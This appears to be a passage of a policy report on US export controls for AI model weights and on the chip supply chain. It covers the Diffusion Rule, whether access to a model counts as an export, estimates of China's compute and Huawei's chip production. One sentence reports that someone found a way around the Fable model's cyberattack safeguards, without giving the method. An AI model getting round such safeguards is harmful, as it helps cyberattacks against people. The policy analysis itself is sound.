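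BIS exempted open-weight models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded the threshold. The second exemption built a test of foreign availability into the rule, so the control would have narrowed automatically as open models improved.

The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also extended American jurisdiction to weights produced abroad on controlled chips. Companies from the United States and its close allies could store controlled weights in most other countries if the facility met certain security requirements. BIS warned cloud companies to be careful when helping most foreign-owned customers train a model with controlled weights, because the weights could easily leave the country "due to their digital nature".

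BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so its control on weights was never tested in practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to GAO, and BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, but the control stayed in the regulations for 22 months.

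### Is using a model an export?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to control access to models without relying on 4E091. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

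Anthropic believed the government had acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Officials considered the flaw serious, while the company called it narrow. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that two weeks later Lutnick granted some trusted partners an exemption for Mythos, and that access to Fable returned on 1 July.

The legal question is whether someone who prompts a model and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is doubtful, because users never see the weights or source code. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By analogy, answers should not all count as releases of the model just because someone could use them to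 distill it.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for published software. This is hard to reconcile with its main argument, because if users never receive the model, selling them access hardly counts as publishing it.

BIS itself took the narrower view in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government's best alternative argument may be that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers that argument plausible, but it supports a control on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign access. No court settled the matter. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that a customer dropped its lawsuit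 after news that the government had rescinded the order.

### How far the encryption comparison goes

Published weights are much like PGP in that people can copy them perfectly, store them in many countries and keep using them after the law changes. American rules do not bind foreign developers who publish their own weights. In July 2026, US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A control on American weights could still protect the most advanced models, but the advantage might last only months.

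Unpublished weights differ from encryption software because an AI company can keep them secret on its own servers and sell customers only the answers. Cipher designers had strong reasons to publish, since encryption works only if the people at both ends have compatible software, and experts trust a cipher more after many outsiders have tried to break it. Most companies with closed models already want to keep their weights secret, so an export control on weights would mainly affect where they put their servers and whom they employ. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude the foreign researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

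Weights are also much harder to recreate than a cipher. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, but a rival with a description of a leading AI model would still have to pay to train it.

Anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to run them. Just loading the two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. An intelligence agency could easily find 25 chips for its own use, but a company serving millions of customers would need thousands. Chip controls can therefore limit large-scale use of stolen weights, even if they can't prevent every use. They do much less to limit the use of small open models, some of which run on a laptop.

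The free-speech argument applies only partly to model weights. EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as restrictions on encryption. But courts protected source code largely because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and people can't read weights that way. A paper or program that explains how to train a model is much closer to Snuffle. Courts have not yet decided how the First Amendment applies to publishing weights.

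The history of encryption is therefore a better guide to controls on training methods than to controls on closed weights. A good method may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and other researchers may discover it independently, as Hansen did with the hydrogen bomb. Closed weights resemble the bomb's materials in that they are expensive to produce, but a thief can copy them in an afternoon.

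## How the chip supply chain limits who can build advanced AI

The argument that chips limit who can build advanced AI has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs very large amounts of compute.
2. That compute comes from chips that only a few firms can make.
3. Governments can deny those chips to a rival and are willing to do so.
4. The rival cannot replace the chips before the denial has served its purpose.

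The premises can hold for one goal and fail for another. A developer may want to build a model that nobody has built before, match someone else's model later, or run a model for many users. These goals need different amounts of compute at different times.

### The scale of a leading training run

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI developers' compute use, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may well have used more, because the compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but developers rarely publish their totals.

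At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The number of H100s needed to train Grok 4 in that time is therefore:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 160,000

The 758 H100s that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese customers under the November 2026 rule could do less than 0.5% of this work in 90 days and would need 52 years to finish the run.

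Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, or only 114,000 chips running for 90 days. The two estimates agree if the chips ran at about 57 per cent of their peak speed instead of 40. Both depend heavily on vague public statements by xAI, so neither is precise. Epoch estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Leading developers have far more compute than one such run needs. Researchers compare fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory and software. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

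| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

More compute does not automatically make a better model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifteenth of Grok 4's total. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Epoch is more confident in its estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. About 8,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days, so a company can train a useful model with a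 small fraction of the compute the leaders have.

### Building first, matching later and serving users

A developer that wants to be first must run many experiments to find out what works. In 2024, most of the compute that OpenAI spent on research and development went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A rival that borrowed 160,000 H100s for three months could repeat a run of Grok 4's size, but it would lack the results of the earlier experiments. If the fivefold annual growth in training compute continued after Grok 4, a leading run a year later would need about 800,000 H100s for 90 days.

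Matching a model later takes much less compute because algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match Grok 4 after two years with about 20,000 H100s running for 90 days. The 758 H100s would be enough after a little over five years. Distillation can shorten the wait further.

Compute also becomes more plentiful. The largest data centre in late 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Extending current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Chip controls can delay a rival from reaching a given level of compute, but they are unlikely to prevent it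 permanently.

Serving users takes chips for as long as the service runs. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute, or about 870,000 H100e, to serve around a billion people, which is one H100e for every 1,150 users. A Chinese company that wanted to serve a billion people with the same compute per user would need about as much compute as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is likely to produce in all of 2026. A smaller or more efficient model could need less, but AI agents, which may work for hours on one request, need more.

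### How few firms make the chips

The best supported of the four premises is that only a few firms can make these chips. TSMC makes most advanced AI processors, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

However, the number of successful chip designers is growing. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU processors, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These are equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year. This gives American developers an alternative to Nvidia but doesn't weaken the chokepoint, because Google's chips depend on TSMC and the same three memory suppliers.

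### China's four routes to compute

China can buy chips under licence, smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. The best available estimates cover different periods, so they cannot be added together:

| Route | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licence-free sales of H20s | 220,000 H100e | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Licensed sales of H200s and similar chips | Roughly 90,000 H100e | Late July to October 2026 |
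| Smuggling | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| Renting abroad | No reliable count | |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 H100e | Forecast for 2026 |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total, which implies that the country had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million. China had enough chips for twelve simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size, but supply was still tight because many companies had to share them for experiments, training and serving customers.

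### Licensed sales

China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as 220,000 H100 equivalents, which is about 1.5 million chips, since an H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP). Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips equal about 1.75 million H100s. The sales therefore added a modest amount to China's capacity for training and far more to its capacity for serving users.

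The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. Much the same happened with the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. In January 2026, the United States began considering H200 licences case by case. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and proof that the sales would not reduce production capacity for American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By July, the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

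Deliveries then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports.

The number of chips has to be estimated from the price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* reports that servers with eight H200s sell on the black market for about $330,000, 50 per cent more than Nvidia's price for China. That implies an Nvidia price of about $27,500 per chip, so $2.4 billion would buy about 87,000 chips. The true number could differ considerably, because Nvidia did not say which products it sold or at what price.

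Reuters reported in November that a much larger supply, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These chips could carry out nearly four training runs of Grok 4's size at once. If Beijing let them in, China would gain almost as much compute as smugglers had brought it by the end of 2025.

These events complicate the premise that governments will deny chips to a rival. The United States restricted the H20, reversed itself within three months, and then offered a chip with almost seven times the H20's TPP. In autumn 2026, the Chinese government was mainly responsible for keeping these chips out of China. The United States has been firmer on newer products. The Trump administration never approved sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite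 US approval*.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP, another American think tank, argued that making any H200s for China would almost certainly take wafers, memory or packaging from chips for American customers. If IFP is right, no large sale could have met the January rule's condition on production capacity, and approving one meant reading the condition generously.

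### Smuggling

The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e combines two methods. The first starts with about 282,000 H100e of chips that are missing or that indictments and journalists say smugglers diverted. Epoch AI lowers this number to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000.

The second method estimates the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adding an allowance for buyers who do not use brokers. This gives about 700,000. The agreement with the first method is encouraging, but both inputs are very uncertain. Epoch used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each seller.

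The first method depends most on the detection rate. Epoch assumes that the authorities and the press find about a quarter of diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. With 282,000 known H100e and no other adjustments, the total would be 2.8 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 350,000 at 80 per cent.

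Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the known chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

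Smuggling probably supplies enough chips to support several Chinese developers, but it is less dependable for a company that wants 100,000 matching chips in one building, with spare parts and manufacturer support.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed inquiry

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use the latest Nvidia processors without importing them. Nobody has published a reliable count of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it. Counting it would be hard even with access to company records, because a data centre may serve several customers, and each customer's share may change every month.

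Indirect evidence comes from the bank Jefferies, which forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At roughly $40,000 for each of Nvidia's B300 processors, $44 billion would buy about a million. Chinese tenants would have used fewer than that, because servers cost more than the processors inside them and because the rule also restricts sales to non-American companies in countries such as Malaysia, even those with no Chinese customers. The forecast still suggests that renting may have been China's largest source of new compute.

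The Megaspeed case shows why renting and smuggling are hard to tell apart. The company's missing processors may be in another data centre outside China, where a Chinese tenant may have been using them lawfully under the rules of the time, or someone may have moved them to China without a licence, which would have been a violation. Investigators have to find the chips to know which happened.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American officials inspected a site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the government announced no charges in its November 2026 statement, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US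 Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*.

The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If both accounts are accurate, one part of the American government was allowing exports to the company while another was investigating it.

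Demand for rented chips had not fallen when the rule appeared. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, was expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. Whether it can still do so depends on how the United States handles the licences.

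### Chips made in China

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend AI processors in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is wider because each Ascend is much weaker. Measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most about 6 per cent within Epoch's margins of error. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips, so China's total output is somewhat higher.

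Most of the 1.5 million depend on memory that is weaker, foreign or both:

| Ascend processors | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory of a kind that Chinese firms already make in quantity |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Smuggled HBM of a newer type |

The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM each have about half the computing power of an H100, for a total of 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028, even though the memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly.

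The processor dies are less of a constraint. Huawei makes its newest Ascend from two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous model, probably to improve yield. At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 30 per cent of the smaller dies would be free of defects, compared with 14 per cent of the larger ones. A wafer fits about 143 of the smaller dies, so about 43 would be good. Making three million dies a year, enough for 1.5 million processors, would then take about 6,000 wafers a month.

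SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's largest foundry, can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Huawei could therefore have a much worse yield than in this example and still get enough dies. But it cannot get high transistor density from SMIC, whose best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

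SMIC has to print its advanced chips with DUV scanners and repeated exposures. Published counts of these scanners in China differ because they measure different things. A count may include every DUV scanner or only the immersion models, which print the finest patterns, and it may cover one year's deliveries or all installed machines. It may also leave out Nikon's machines or include machines in foreign-owned factories in China. Delivery figures include scanners that buyers keep in storage, which produce no chips.

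Suppose, for illustration, that an immersion scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time, making about 115,000 exposures a month. If an advanced wafer needs 35 immersion exposures, 18 scanners could handle about 60,000 wafers a month. A real factory would need more, because some layers require the most accurate machines. Even if China had hundreds of immersion scanners, that total would be a poor guide to its capacity for AI chips, since most of the scanners would be making simpler products. The MATCH Act's ban on new immersion scanners would therefore affect SMIC's growth sooner than its present output.

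Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). In theory, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in six months. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much compute and could do it in less than two weeks.

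Software makes the real gap larger. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies have since made bolder claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines one by the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. If each had half an H100's power and ran at 40 per cent of its peak, they could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The claim is therefore plausible in terms of raw computing power, but keeping so many chips working together is the harder task.

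Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 per cent as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. The premise that China cannot soon replace foreign chips with its own therefore looks sound for a government that wants to limit China's share of world compute this decade. It is much weaker for a government that wants to stop any Chinese company from training a model at today's leading scale, because the chips already in China are enough for that.

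### Buyers outside China

Most organisations that cannot build a leading model face no export ban. They lack money, a place in the queue, or electricity.

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so a university that rents 500 of them for 90 days pays about $2.2 million. That buys 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of one per cent of the total used to train Grok 4. This is enough to train small models, refine open ones and study how they work, but not to test whether a finding holds at the largest scale. Academics who want to do that have to borrow compute or work with a company.

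The gap between leading and smaller firms is growing too. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. A start-up that raised $500 million could pay for one training run the size of Grok 4's, but would have almost nothing left for experiments, staff or serving customers.

Buyers with enough money may still be unable to get chips when every part is scarce. IFP reports that some customers offered twice the regular price to secure supplies in 2026. Large buyers also order first. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, which leaves less than half for all other chip designers combined. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its next flagship processor because memory is scarce and expensive. Some leading developers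 make up shortfalls by renting computing capacity from competitors. Anthropic and Google, for example, rent it from SpaceX, which owns xAI's former data centres.

The 160,000 H100s in the Grok 4 calculation would need about 270 megawatts at full load, including networking and cooling. A site of that size can take years to connect to the grid. xAI seems to have avoided the wait for Grok 4 by running its data centre mainly on mobile gas turbines, which are expensive and can be used only if the local government tolerates them.

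Countries other than the United States and China have little AI compute. Roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP, and Epoch's figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Subtracting the American share and China's 2 million leaves about 3.5 million for all other countries combined, or twice what OpenAI used. This estimate is rough because it combines two organisations' figures, and American cloud companies own some of the compute in those countries. A wealthy state could still buy enough chips for one large training run, but it would need American approval if chip exports to it required a licence. It would also compete with buyers that order every quarter.

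### Better algorithms and open models

If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling, a chip shortage matters less each year to a developer trying to match an existing model. The falling requirement does little for a developer that wants to be first, because the leaders can use the same efficiency improvements on more chips. They also have more compute for discovering further improvements, which they may keep secret.

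When the frontier moves quickly, even a large advantage in compute gives only a short lead. If Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones by only about six months, that is therefore weaker evidence against export controls than it seems. Suppose that each year compute for leading models grows fivefold and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as productive. The leaders' effective compute then grows 14-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of their compute, growing at the same rate and using the same algorithms, would be about ten months behind. If the growth in compute slowed to a doubling each year, the same tenfold gap would mean a lag of about 16 months.

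The calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new algorithms immediately, which overstates their speed, but it leaves out distillation, which helps them catch up. They can therefore be only months behind despite a large disadvantage in chips. The main disagreement is about how much a few months matter. They may matter a lot for cyberattacks or for automating AI research, where an early lead could produce further gains, but much less for a translation service.

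Serving a released model to the public also takes many chips. China's relative position is better here than in training. Huawei's newest Ascend chip, at a likely price of about $20,000, offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, but there are too few of these Ascend chips for this to help much yet. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4 per cent as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028.

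### Stockpiles

Chinese firms accumulated more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend processors. The stockpile hid much of the ban's effect for two years.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, production would then take until about 2028 to reach 1 million H100e a year, close to the 880,000 that Huawei is making in 2026 with HBM from all its sources. Huawei can reduce the drop by continuing to make processors with slower memory or by smuggling more HBM. The stockpile therefore delays the effect of the HBM controls, which will have their first full test in 2027. Their effect will then depend on whether domestic factories are ready to replace the stockpile.

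### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Chinese chip designers, like Chinese toolmakers, gain customers when foreign rivals cannot sell. Domestic suppliers such as Hygon and MetaX shipped sizeable volumes while Nvidia was largely absent from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

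This effect may be strongest in software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading AI companies have spent years finding faults in them. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's tools, and Huawei can fix them. A software fix can reach every customer in a day, while a memory factory takes years to build. Still, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

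Supporters of controls answer that Huawei is too far behind for faster growth to matter soon. CFR claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is too strong if it refers to Huawei's total production, because a hundredfold increase from 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's output for 2026. On Epoch's figures, the claim holds only for the 120,000 H100e that Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM.

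The United States offered H200s and Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing refused to admit most of them to protect domestic suppliers. This is evidence that selling more chips would not end China's drive for self-reliance. Earlier American restrictions may have taught Beijing that such offers can be withdrawn, so controls probably strengthened its resolve. But that lesson would be hard to reverse now, and lifting the controls would immediately give Chinese developers better chips without necessarily taking customers from Huawei.
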